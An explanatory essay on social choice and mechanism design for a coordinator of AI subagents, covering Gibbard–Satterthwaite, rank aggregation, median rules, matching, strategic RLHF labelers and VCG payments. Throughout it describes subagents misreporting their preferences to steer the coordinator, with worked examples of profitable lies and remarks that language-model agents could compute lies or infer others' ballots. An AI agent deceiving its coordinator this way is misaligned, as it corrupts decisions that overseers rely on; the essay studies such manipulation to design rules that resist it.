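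A debate among subagents fits this definition. A subagent's strategy specifies its opening statement and its reply to every possible transcript. The coordinator can be a language model that reads the whole discussion and picks a design, as long as the same transcript always leads to the same choice.

Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and gives every participant a dominant strategy whatever its preferences, then one participant is a dictator who can force any outcome. Adding rounds of debate doesn't help. If a debate gave every subagent a dominant strategy, then by the revelation principle the coordinator could replace it with a truthful voting rule that has the same outcomes, and with three or more outcomes that rule would be a dictatorship.

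Debate can still improve a decision that depends on facts. The theorem takes each agent's preferences as given, but in a real discussion an agent may learn something and change its mind, or a rival may point to a log that contradicts its claim. However, debate can't guarantee that an agent will do best by being honest about what it wants, and free text lets agents give misleading reasons like those in Taraz and colleagues' simulated company.

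### Chance

Randomness allows some new truthful rules, but not many. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studies rules that turn rankings into a probability for each option. Agents must compare lotteries under these rules, so Gibbard assumes that they maximize expected utility. A rule is truthful if no agent can raise its expected utility by misreporting its ranking.

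One truthful rule is to draw a ballot at random and choose its first option. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, using the ballots already submitted. Misreporting a ranking affects an agent's vote only when the draw produces a pair that the agent has put in the wrong order, and then its vote goes to the option it likes less. A third rule is to flip a coin to choose between the first two. The table shows what each rule would do in the four-design example with honest ballots.

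| | A | B | C | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 20.7 |
| Random pair, then majority vote | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 17.8 |
| Coin flip between the two rules | 1/3 | 7/12 | 1/12 | 19.3 |

Gibbard calls these rules unattractive and proves that no truthful rule of this kind is much better. Every such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either ignores all ballots but one or can choose only between two fixed options.

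The random-pair rule sometimes picks C, although all three agents prefer both A and B. The coordinator could prevent this by requiring that an option never win when every agent prefers the same alternative to it. With three or more options, this requirement leaves only random dictatorship, a lottery that decides which agent gets its favorite.

Even random dictatorship can leave every agent worse off than necessary. Suppose one agent values three options at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. A random ballot gives each an expected value of 5, but both would get 9 if the coordinator chose the second option. Gibbard shows that if the coordinator also rules out any lottery that every agent would trade for another, only an ordinary dictatorship still makes honesty always the best choice.

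Gibbard considers all these rules grossly defective for community decisions, but that seems too harsh for a coordinator making many small choices. In the example, a random ballot yields only a third of a point less welfare than always choosing B, and it needs no information about valuations. A random ballot would be a poor choice where one subagent's favorite could be disastrous for the others.

These results assume that no agent is indifferent between two options. If agents can report ties, another truthful rule is serial dictatorship, in which one agent narrows the options to those it likes best, a second chooses among these, and so on. Suppose a compliance checker cares only about whether a design follows the rules. It could approve every design that does, and the speed agent could then pick the fastest. But if the first agent has a single favorite, the second has no say.

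### Asking for a ranking instead of a winner

A coordinator sometimes needs an ordered list, such as a queue of bugs to fix. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) shows that in many cases a voting rule that produces such a list still can't make honesty always the best choice. This is true even though a list may seem to leave more room for compromise, since an agent that loses the argument over first place can still influence the rest of the order.

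To define a profitable lie, we have to know which of two lists an agent prefers. Lederer assumes that an agent prefers the list that disagrees with its own ranking on fewer pairs of options. The number of such disagreements is the Kemeny distance. The Kemeny rule, the best-known method of combining rankings, chooses the list with the smallest total Kemeny distance from the ballots.

Lederer gives an example with five agents, one of which truly ranks the options B, C, D, A. If all are honest, the Kemeny rule produces D, A, B, C, which disagrees with this agent's ranking on four of the six pairs. If the agent swaps B and C on its ballot, the rule produces C, D, A, B, which disagrees with its true ranking on only three.

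The main theorem is about truthful rules that treat all agents alike and rank one option above another in the final list whenever every agent does. No such rule exists when there are at least five options and an even number of agents, or exactly four options and a number of agents divisible by four.

Lederer used a computer for the hard part of the proof. For two agents and five options, there are 14,400 combinations of ballots and 120 possible lists for each combination. Lederer translated the requirements into a logical formula with 227,880 true-or-false variables that could be satisfied only if a suitable rule existed. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, proved in under a minute that no such values exist. It did the same for four agents and four options.

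Two short arguments extend these results to larger cases. If a suitable rule existed for more options, the coordinator could use it for fewer by adding dummy options at the bottom of every ballot. If a suitable rule existed for six agents, for example, it would also work for two, with each ballot counted three times. Lederer had the whole theorem checked in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs step by step. A written version of the proof for two agents and five options takes more than 20 pages.

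The theorem does not cover three subagents ranking four designs, and the solver found that suitable rules exist for four options with three or five agents. However, these rules have a serious drawback. When majority votes on each pair of options form a consistent ranking, a coordinator would normally want to adopt it, but Lederer shows that no truthful rule always adopts that ranking when there are four options and three or more agents.

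For AI systems, the requirement to treat all agents alike may be the easiest to drop. It is a matter of fairness among human voters, but a coordinator doesn't owe its subagents an equal say. Lederer cites truthful rules that treat agents unequally without making any of them a dictator. Dropping the requirement doesn't avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which never assumes equal treatment. The assumption about distances also matters, because if the coordinator will act only on the first item, an agent cares only about that item, and choosing a list is the same as choosing a winner.

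### How often lying pays, and who would notice

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that for at least one combination of true rankings, some agent can get a better outcome by lying. Three agents can rank four designs in 13,824 combinations, and the theorem doesn't rule out honesty being best in 13,823 of them.

Later work sets a minimum for the share of combinations in which some agent can gain by lying. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, suppose that every ranking is equally likely for every agent. Let ε be the smallest share of combinations in which one would have to change a rule's winner to make the rule truthful. With n agents and k ≥ 3 options, the share in which a lie pays is then at least

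ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

For three agents and four designs, this bound is less than 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which is far less informative than one in 13,824. Mossel and Rácz say they did not try to make the bound tight. It matters because, as n and k grow, it falls only as a power of each, not exponentially.

Since the late 1980s, some researchers had hoped that a voting rule could be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie took too much computation. But the proofs of difficulty concerned the worst case. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) concluded that computational difficulty cannot hide profitable lies completely under rules that treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz later extended this to other rules and showed that even randomly reordering four neighboring options on a random agent's ballot produces a profitable lie with a probability that is not exponentially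 small. With four designs, computational difficulty offers no protection, because an agent that knows the other ballots can try all 24 ballots it could submit.

How much an agent can gain by lying depends on the voting rule. Lederer measures an agent's satisfaction with a list by the number of pairs of options on which it agrees with the agent's ranking, and finds the largest factor by which a lie can increase this number. The factor is unlimited under the Borda count, because a lie can raise the number from zero. With ten options, it is at least 35 for the Kemeny rule but only 8 for a rule that orders the options by the worst place any agent gives them. These are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the typical gain.

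An agent might also fail to tell a profitable lie. Vlek lists three reasons: ignorance, integrity and stupidity. Ignorance should be common among subagents that work in separate contexts and never see one another's ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how well ignorance protects against strategic voting. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network knew its own preferences but had only partial information about the other voters' preferences, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first or which candidate a majority preferred in each pair.

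The Borda count was easy to exploit. Even fairly small networks learned to profit from lying when they knew only which candidate the majority preferred in each pair. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, was much harder to exploit, although a voter who knew every ballot could do so quite profitably. Two rules based on pairwise contests, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the hardest to exploit overall. When Holliday and colleagues placed voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map and let voters prefer nearby candidates, even the best networks failed to profit from lying under either rule.

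Both rules choose any option that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. In the four-design example, B wins this way because two of the three agents rank it first, and the security agent can't change that with any ballot. But Holliday and colleagues studied a single strategic voter facing honest ones, and their networks had to learn from examples. A subagent running on a large language model could reason about the voting rule directly. It may also be able to guess the other subagents' ballots if they run on the same model and it knows their instructions. Keeping the ballots secret would then give the coordinator less protection.

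## When are honest reports safe without payments?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when at least three options can win and agents may rank them in any order. If either condition fails, a coordinator may be able to find a truthful rule that isn't a dictatorship. Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, single out two such cases besides those with payments: agents whose preferences follow a single scale, and agents that care only about which item they receive.

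Agents can't gain by lying in a majority vote between two options, but if the options are picked in advance, agents might all dislike both. The coordinator can do better by splitting a decision into yes-or-no questions, such as whether to encrypt the logs and whether to cache results, and holding a majority vote on each. Honesty is then a dominant strategy if each agent's preferred answer to one question doesn't depend on the outcomes of the others.

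Honest reports are also safe under majority voting with more than two options if one option always beats each of the others in a pairwise vote. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives a short proof. Suppose A beats every other option when all agents are honest. An agent that prefers B to A already votes for B over A, so changing its ballot can't make B beat A. The proof assumes that a pairwise winner still exists after the lie. If a false ballot can create a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the coordinator needs another rule to break it, and the guarantee fails.

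### One scale

Suppose three subagents share a machine and need a single time limit for all their jobs. They want 2, 5 and 9 hours, and each likes a limit less the further it is above or below its favorite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The table shows what happens when the third subagent exaggerates and the coordinator uses either the median or the mean of the reports.

| Third agent's report | Median | Mean |
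|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | 5 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 5 | 35.7 |

Under the mean, the third agent gets exactly the limit it wants by claiming 20. Under the median, it can't raise the limit, because a claim above 5 has no effect and a claim below 5 lowers it. The first agent wants a lower limit but can only raise it, and the second already has its favorite. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for all three.

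The honest ballots in the four-design example also fit a scale that runs A, B, C, D. The agents' favorites are A, B and B, so the median is B, and the security agent can't change that. But the restriction is strong, since only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four options fit a given scale.

A subagent could plausibly violate this condition. Suppose the third agent's job is worthless unless it runs for the full 9 hours. If the agent can't have 9 hours, it may prefer a limit of 2 to a limit of 5, because the machine is free sooner. It then gains by reporting 2 instead of 9, which moves the median from 5 to 2.

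The median also doesn't account for how much each agent cares. Suppose the third agent loses 3 points for each hour between the limit and its favorite, while the others lose 1 point per hour. The group loses 15 points in total with a limit of 5, but would lose only 11 with a limit of 9. The coordinator can't use this information without giving the third agent a reason to exaggerate.

The economist Hervé Moulin found the other truthful rules for this setting in 1980. Suppose a rule treats all agents alike and never picks an option if another would be better for some agents and worse for none. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* explains, such a rule is truthful exactly when it has the form

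median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where p₁ to pₙ are the reported favorites of n agents and the α's are n − 1 fixed numbers. The fixed numbers act like the votes of extra "phantom" voters. For the three agents above and a scale from 0 to 24 hours, the coordinator has two phantom votes to place.

| Phantom votes | Time limit |
|---|---|
| 0 and 24 | 5 (the median) |
| 0 and 0 | 2 (the lowest report) |
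| 24 and 24 | 9 (the highest report) |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |

A coordinator can use phantom votes to build in its own view of a sensible limit, as long as it sets them before it sees the reports. Phantom votes also solve the problem that an even number of agents has no single middle report. If two agents want 2 and 5 hours and the coordinator takes the midpoint, the second can get its 5 hours by claiming 8. If the coordinator instead adds one phantom vote and takes the median, the second agent can't gain by exaggerating.

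An agent may still fail to see that honesty is best. Bade and Gonczarowski use a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness, under which the worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the best result of a lie whenever the agent has to choose. The median fails this standard because the worst limit an agent might get by being honest can be worse for it than the best limit it might get by lying. The lowest-report rule can meet the standard if the coordinator raises the limit hour by hour until some agent says stop. No agent then has a reason to say stop before its preferred limit or to stay silent once the limit reaches it.

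### Several scales

If the agents must agree on both a time limit and a memory limit, the coordinator can take the median of each. Agents still have no reason to misreport if each has a favorite value on each scale that doesn't depend on the other scale. An agent that needs more hours when it has less memory doesn't meet this condition, because its favorite number of hours depends on the memory limit. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) traces this line of work to a 1983 paper by Kim Border and James Jordan.

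Taking the median of each quantity separately can also produce an absurd combination. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three voters dividing a budget, each of whom wants all of it spent on a different purpose. Each purpose receives votes of 1, 0 and 0, so every median is 0 and none of the budget is spent.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, would split the budget equally here. But voters can sometimes gain by lying. In one simple example, an honest report leaves the result about 15% further from the voter's target than a lie would, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in other cases the ratio of the two distances can be arbitrarily large.

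Whether honest reports are safe also depends on the shape of the set of options. Suppose the subagents are choosing the time of a daily restart. Each prefers times close to its favorite, as in the time-limit problem, but the times form a circle, with no lowest or highest value. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proved that on a circle, a sphere or any similar curved boundary, a truthful rule that respects unanimous agreement must be a dictatorship. If points inside the boundary were also possible outcomes, a weighted average of the agents' favorites would be truthful in the paper's model. The restart can't use that rule because the average of midnight and noon, for example, is the center of a 24-hour clock, which isn't a time.

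### Assigning tasks

A coordinator that hands out tasks chooses among complete assignments, and three agents and three tasks already allow six. But an agent that cares only about its own task is indifferent between all assignments that give it the same task, so the theorem's condition that agents may have any ranking doesn't hold.

The simplest truthful rule is again serial dictatorship, in which agents take turns choosing from the remaining tasks. An agent's report has no effect on what is left when its turn comes, so it does best by taking its favorite. This depends on each agent getting just one task. If the agents had a second turn, the first agent might start with a task that others want and leave its favorite until later because nobody else wants it.

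The order in which agents choose can reduce total welfare. Suppose one agent values two tasks at 10 and 9, and another values them at 10 and 0. If the first agent chooses first, it takes the task both prefer, and total welfare is 10 instead of the 19 they would get if the second agent chose first. Drawing the order at random is fairer but yields only 14.5 on average.

Serial dictatorship also ignores who would do each task well. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, uses preferences on both sides. Suppose each task has an owner who ranks the agents. Each agent proposes to the owner of its favorite task. Each owner provisionally keeps the best proposal and rejects the rest. Rejected agents propose to their next choice, and an owner can drop its current agent for a better one. The matching becomes final when no rejected agent has anyone left to propose to.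 It is stable, meaning that no agent and owner would both prefer each other to what they have.

The agents, as the proposing side, can't gain by lying about their preferences. The owners can, as this example shows.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Debugging | Testing |
| Agent 2 | Testing | Debugging |
| Debugging owner | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |
| Testing owner | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |

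If everyone is honest, both agents immediately get their first choice and both owners get their second. Suppose instead that the debugging owner falsely says Agent 1 is unacceptable. Agent 1 then proposes to the testing owner, who drops Agent 2 in favor of Agent 1, and Agent 2 proposes to the debugging owner. Both owners now have their first choice, and both agents have their second. The lie has replaced the agents' best stable matching with the owners' best. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) cites a general result that the best stable matching for one side is always the worst stable matching for the other.

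If the owners proposed instead, the agents would be the ones with a reason to misreport. According to *Compatibility between Stability and Strategy-Proofness* (2023), Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that when participants may have any preferences, no rule that always produces a stable matching makes honest reporting safe for both sides.

A coordinator that owns all the tasks can avoid this problem by ranking the subagents by their past test scores, so that only the subagents have preferences to report. If it uses the same ranking for every task, deferred acceptance gives the same result as serial dictatorship in order of score. But the guarantee covers only reported preferences. If the coordinator ranks subagents by the skills they claim, a subagent can get a better task by exaggerating its skills.

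People don't always trust the guarantee that honesty is safe. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, cite evidence that a significant share of applicants misreport in systems with this guarantee, despite advice to be honest. They prove that in general no procedure for finding stable matchings is obviously strategyproof. Serial dictatorship is obviously strategyproof as long as agents choose one after another instead of submitting full rankings in advance.

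### Settling for small gains

A coordinator may accept a rule that lets agents gain by lying, as long as the gain is always small. A rule is ε-truthful if no agent can gain more than ε by lying.

An agent may gain little from misreporting when there are many others. On a scale from 0 to 24 hours, one agent among n can move the mean by at most 24/n hours, which is 8 hours with three agents and less than a minute and a half with a thousand. Deferred acceptance is approximately truthful for both sides in some models of large markets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the gain under the geometric median is also limited when there are many voters and their reports are drawn independently from a suitable distribution. The limit is looser when opinions vary much more along some dimensions than others.

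These results are of little use to a coordinator with three to five subagents. Even when no single agent has much influence, their misreports can add up. If all thousand agents exaggerate, with those who want a longer limit reporting 24 hours and the rest reporting 0, the mean can move by hours.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a small gain from misreporting may not justify the effort of gathering information and working out the best lie, or the risk of exposure. An AI agent may need only a few seconds of computing to work out the lie. It still risks exposure if someone can check its report, but a preference leaves little to check.

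### When lies are hard to find

For many voting rules, finding a profitable lie has been proved NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. This difficulty might deter lying, but Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* that such proofs don't rule out shortcuts that usually work.

This protection is weak against an AI agent that can write and run code, even with many more than four designs. Ten options allow only about 3.6 million rankings, so the agent could try them all. Twenty options allow over 2 quintillion, too many to try one by one, but the agent needs to find only one profitable lie, not the best one. The difficulty might at most slow down an agent that had to decide immediately in an election with many options.

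Keeping subagents from learning each other's votes is a better defense. Berker and colleagues note that under many rules, a voter must know a significant portion of the other votes to be sure that a lie won't backfire. Subagents might guess those votes from one another's instructions, so the coordinator would have to keep both the instructions and the ballots secret.

### How many votes a lie is worth

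Berker and colleagues propose a way to compare rules that all reward some lies. They count how many extra copies of an agent's honest ballot it would take to get a result at least as good for the agent as the result of its best lie. The result must stay at least that good if more copies are added, because under some rules extra honest votes can hurt the voter who casts them. A rule's manipulation leverage is the largest number of extra copies that any election requires.

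In the four-design example, the security agent overturned B's Borda count lead of 8 points to 7 by ranking B last. This lie changed the winner just as two extra copies of the agent's honest ballot would have. One extra copy would produce a tie at 10 points, and two would make A win by 13 to 12.

The most an agent can gain by lying is also two under the Borda count with four options, however many agents vote. The table gives the leverage of three rules for m options and n agents.

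| Rule | Leverage | With 4 options and 101 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 50 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 100 |

Berker and colleagues prove that if a rule treats all agents alike and lets every option win in some election, its leverage can't stay below m − 2 for every number of agents. In this sense, no such rule can do better than the Borda count. They also find that low leverage conflicts with majority rule, because any rule that always elects a majority's first choice has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2.

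For a small team, plurality can be better than the Borda count. With three agents and four options, its leverage is 1.

These results seem to contradict the experiments of Holliday and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. In the experiments, the Borda count was easy to exploit and Minimax was among the hardest rules to exploit, yet Minimax has a leverage of about two-thirds of n when there are four options. Lies may often help under the Borda count without ever being worth many votes, while a lie under Minimax may be hard to find but very powerful. The experiments seem the better guide for a fixed team of subagents, since its members can't recruit honest allies. If an owner can add copies of an agent at will, the extra votes are a problem even when every ballot is honest.

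### Learning from strategic labelers

Similar problems arise when developers train an AI model on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers compare pairs of a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce what they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who misreport their preferences to steer the model.

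In their setup, each action has a list of numerical features, and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose action a has features (1/2, 1/2) and action b has (3/4, 0). The first labeler's weights are (1, 0) and the second's are (0, 1), so each cares about only one feature. Action a gives a total reward of 1 and b gives 3/4, so an algorithm that maximizes the total picks a. If the first labeler answers as if its weights were (1, −1), the totals appear to be 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, and the algorithm picks b. The lie raises the first labeler's reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and reduces the second's from 1/2 to zero. In other examples, a single labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care greatly about a feature that matters to nobody.

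Kleine Buening and colleagues show that truthful algorithms can also do badly. Their proof turns any voting problem into an RLHF problem. Each option becomes an action with its own feature. A labeler's reward is 1 for its first choice, slightly less than 1 for its second, and close to zero for the rest, decreasing with rank. A truthful RLHF algorithm would therefore yield a truthful voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either be a dictatorship or have at most two options that can ever win.

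If the algorithm is a dictatorship, the dictator might rank X first and Y second while the other labelers all rank Y first and X last. The algorithm then picks X, which gives the k labelers an average reward of about 1/k, although Y would have given nearly 1. If the algorithm can only ever pick one of two options, every labeler might rank both near the bottom, and the average reward is close to zero. So in the worst case, any truthful algorithm's average reward is at least (k − 1)/k below that of the best option, or two-thirds below with three labelers. Gibbard's theorem on voting with chance extends the result to algorithms that randomize.

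More data can't remove this loss, so Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. Their algorithm estimates each labeler's weights, with a margin of error, from that labeler's comparisons. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the behavior that does best when those medians are as unfavorable as the margins of error allow.

The key assumption is that the model's possible behaviors form a box, meaning the model can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would turn a feature all the way up when its median weight was positive and all the way down when the median was negative. With an odd number of labelers, this is a separate majority vote on each feature, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

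Since the algorithm has to estimate the weights, it is only approximately truthful. With high probability, labeler i can gain at most about

κᵢ · √(d/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeler. The factor κᵢ is larger when the comparisons cover the possible behaviors poorly. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons.

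The algorithm's loss compared with the best behavior has two parts. One comes from errors in the estimates and shrinks with more comparisons. The other comes from using medians instead of means and shrinks roughly as √(d/k) as the number of labelers grows. The proof of the second part treats the labelers' weights as random draws from one distribution.

The labelers in this work are people, but the same worst-case loss applies to subagents, because the proof uses only the labelers' preferences and the final choice. The median algorithm is harder to apply to subagents. A coordinator may have only three of them, and their owner may have deliberately given them different goals, so they aren't a random sample. Four fixed designs don't form a box either, because choosing one rules out the others. The options come closer to a box when the coordinator builds a design from separate features, such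 as encryption and caching.

An AI agent's preferences may also be less stable than a person's. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out that the same model can report incompatible rankings under different prompts. The coordinator should therefore treat the model and its prompt together as the agent. An owner who writes the prompts can then try to assign single-peaked goals instead of hoping that the agents have them. But the guarantee depends on the preferences the agent acts on, and an instruction to aim for 9 hours doesn't ensure that the agent prefers 5 hours to 2.

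## How do Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments make honesty the best choice?

With payments, a coordinator can choose the outcome with the highest welfare without restricting what its subagents may want. Each agent pays for the effect of its report on the others, so a lie that changes the decision in its favor raises its payment by at least as much as it gains. The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this method between 1961 and 1973. It works only if the agents value whatever they pay with, and the next section examines whether AI agents do.

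### The second-price auction

The simplest case is an auction of one item. Suppose three subagents value the same hour on a fast machine at 10, 7 and 4, and the coordinator wants to give it to the one that values it most. Nisan explains why the two obvious payment rules reward misreporting. If the hour is free, every subagent gains by exaggerating. If the winner pays its own bid, the first subagent gains nothing by bidding its true value of 10 and does better by bidding just above 7.

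Vickrey's solution was to let the highest bidder win but charge it the second-highest bid. Here the winner pays 7 and gains 3. To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, take an agent that values the hour at v, and let p be the highest bid among the others.

- If v is above p, an honest bid wins and gains v − p. Any other bid above p has the same result, and a bid below p loses and gains nothing.
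- If v is below p, an honest bid loses and gains nothing. A bid above p would win, but the agent would pay p for something worth less than p.

An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it wins. If the agent's value v equals the price p, it gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

Charging winners their own bids can also give the item to the agent who values it most, but only if the agents guess well about one another. Nisan works out an example with two bidders, Alice and Bob, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose Bob bids half his value. If Alice's value is a and she bids x, up to one half, she wins with probability 2x and expects to gain 2x(a − x). This is largest when x = a/2, so bidding half their value is each bidder's best reply to the other. The bidder with the higher value still wins, and the seller's average revenue is 1/3,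 the same as in a second-price auction. But Alice has to know how Bob's values are distributed and how he bids, neither of which she needs to know in a second-price auction.

If the coordinator has two identical hours to give out, the agents with values of 10 and 7 win, and each pays 4, the highest losing bid. Charging each winner the next bid below its own would reward misreporting, because the top bidder would pay 7 by bidding 10 but only 4 by bidding 5.

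### The general mechanism

The VCG mechanism extends the second-price auction to any set of outcomes. Each agent i reports a valuation wᵢ. The coordinator chooses the outcome x* with the highest reported welfare and charges agent i the Clarke payment

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x*).

The first term is the welfare the others could have had without agent i, and the second is the welfare they get with it. In the auction of one hour, the others could have had 7 without the winner and get 0 with it, so the winner pays 7. The losers pay nothing because their presence doesn't change the outcome.

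In the four-design example, the coordinator chooses B, and the payments are as follows.

| | Best total for the others | Their total under B | Payment | Value of B minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agent | 15 (from B) | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed agent | 15 (from A) | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost agent | 15 (from A) | 14 | 1 | 6 |

The security agent pays nothing because B would still win without it. The other two pay because A would win if either of them were absent.

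The security agent can still make A win by claiming a value of 12 for it. But the other two agents then get 10 instead of the 15 they could have had. The security agent pays the difference of 5, so its payoff falls from 6 to 5. Its original lie, reporting only 4 for B, has the same result because its report affects its payment only by changing the outcome.

The speed agent doesn't benefit from understating its value for B. If it reports anything above 7, B still wins and the agent still pays 2. If it reports less than 7, A wins, and the agent pays nothing but gets only 5.

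The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy takes four steps. Fix the other agents' reports, whatever they are. Agent i's payoff is

vᵢ(x*) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x*)] − maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x).

1. The last term depends only on the other agents' reports, so agent i can't affect it.
2. The bracket is total welfare, counting agent i's true valuation and the others' reported ones. Agent i therefore wants the outcome that makes the bracket as large as possible.
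3. If agent i is honest, wᵢ equals vᵢ, and the coordinator chooses the outcome that maximizes this bracket.
4. A lie can only lead to an outcome for which the bracket is the same or smaller, so it can't raise agent i's payoff. ∎

For the security agent, the bracket is 21 under B and 20 under A, and the last term is 15, so its payoff is 6 under B and 5 under A. The proof holds even if the other agents misreport, but it assumes that each agent acts alone. A later section covers agents that collude or use several identities.

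Nisan also proves that in every truthful mechanism, the other agents' reports set a price for each outcome, and the mechanism chooses the available outcome that is best for the agent at those prices. The security agent faces prices of 5 for A, 0 for B, 13 for C and 15 for D. B is best for it at these prices, and the coordinator will choose B if the agent reports honestly.

### Groves's family and Clarke's choice

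The proof would still work with any other last term that agent i can't affect. The general form of the payment is

pᵢ = hᵢ(w₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(x*),

where hᵢ can be any function of the other agents' reports. Mechanisms that choose the outcome with the highest reported welfare and use payments of this form are called Groves mechanisms.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a problem much like the coordinator's. The head of an organization makes decisions that affect several subunits, each run by a manager who knows things the head does not. A manager may gain by sending the head false information. Groves compared three ways of paying the managers.

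A wage that depends on making the right decision works only if the head knows what the right decision was. A share of the organization's total profit gives managers a reason to be honest, but one manager's bad decision then reduces everyone's pay. Under Groves's scheme, each manager receives their own subunit's profit plus the profit the head expects the other subunits to make, minus a fixed charge. A colleague's bad decision no longer affects a manager's pay, although a colleague's false message still can. The head doesn't need to know how accurate the messages are.

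In that paper, honesty was a manager's best choice if the other managers were honest and made good decisions. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits a 1975 paper by Groves and Loeb with showing that honesty is a dominant strategy when agents can report their preferences in full.

The simplest Groves mechanism sets every hᵢ to zero, so the coordinator pays each agent the total value that the others get. In the four-design example, it would pay out 15, 13 and 14, a total of 42, which is twice the welfare that B creates. Clarke instead sets hᵢ to the most welfare the others could have without agent i, which turns these large subsidies into small charges.

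### Voluntary participation and deficits

If every outcome remains available when an agent is absent, Clarke payments are never negative, because the others can't get more total value from x* than from the outcome that is best for them as a group. The coordinator therefore never has to put in money.

An honest agent also never loses by taking part, provided no agent gives any outcome a negative value. Agent i's payoff is total welfare under x* minus what the others would get from y, the outcome that is best for them. Total welfare under x* is at least as high as under y, and total welfare under y is at least what the others get from it, because agent i's own value for y is at least zero. Agent i's payoff is therefore at least zero.

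This guarantee can fail when an outcome has negative value for a subagent. Suppose a fourth subagent has to maintain the chosen design, and the work makes A and B worth −3 to it, while C and D are worth 0. B still wins, and the maintenance agent pays nothing but ends up with −3. It would rather stay out if that spared it the work. An owner can require its own subagents to take part. Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026) make this point about planning units inside a single company in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, and contrast them with outside suppliers, who can refuse.

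Deficits arise when an agent brings something that the others can't have without it. Suppose one subagent, the seller, has reserved a machine hour worth 4 to it, and another, the buyer, values the hour at 7. The buyer gets 7 with the seller and 0 without it, so the seller's Clarke payment is 0 − 7, which means it receives 7. Without the buyer, the seller would keep the hour, so the buyer pays 4. The trade creates 3 points of welfare, and the coordinator has to contribute the 3 points that the buyer's payment doesn't cover.

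Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern in a mechanism that a retailer could use to plan deliveries with a supplier. Agents that compete tend to produce a surplus, while agents that need each other tend to produce a deficit. The retailer both runs this mechanism and takes part in it, and overall it ends up exactly as well off as it would have been without cooperating. The supplier gets the whole gain. The retailer can charge the supplier a fixed fee without changing the plan or giving the supplier a reason to lie, but the supplier will stay out if the fee is more than it expects to gain.

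### Are there other truthful mechanisms?

A coordinator that wants truthful reports and always chooses the outcome with the highest welfare has little choice about payments. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that every truthful mechanism that always chooses this outcome is a Groves mechanism. Their proof assumed that agents could have a very wide range of valuations, such as all continuous ones. It left open whether a coordinator could find better payments by assuming more about what its agents want.

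Holmström showed that this usually doesn't help. The result holds whenever the set of possible valuations is smoothly connected, meaning that any valuation in the set can change gradually into any other without leaving the set. This is true, for example, if every weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible.

The four-design example shows why. The other two agents value A at 10 in total and B at 15, so the coordinator should switch from B to A when the security agent values A over 5 more than B. A must therefore cost the security agent exactly 5 more than B. If the difference in price were 4, an agent that valued A 4.5 more than B would lie to get A. If it were 6, an agent that valued A 5.5 more would lie to get B. The coordinator can still add the same amount to every price through its choice of hᵢ.

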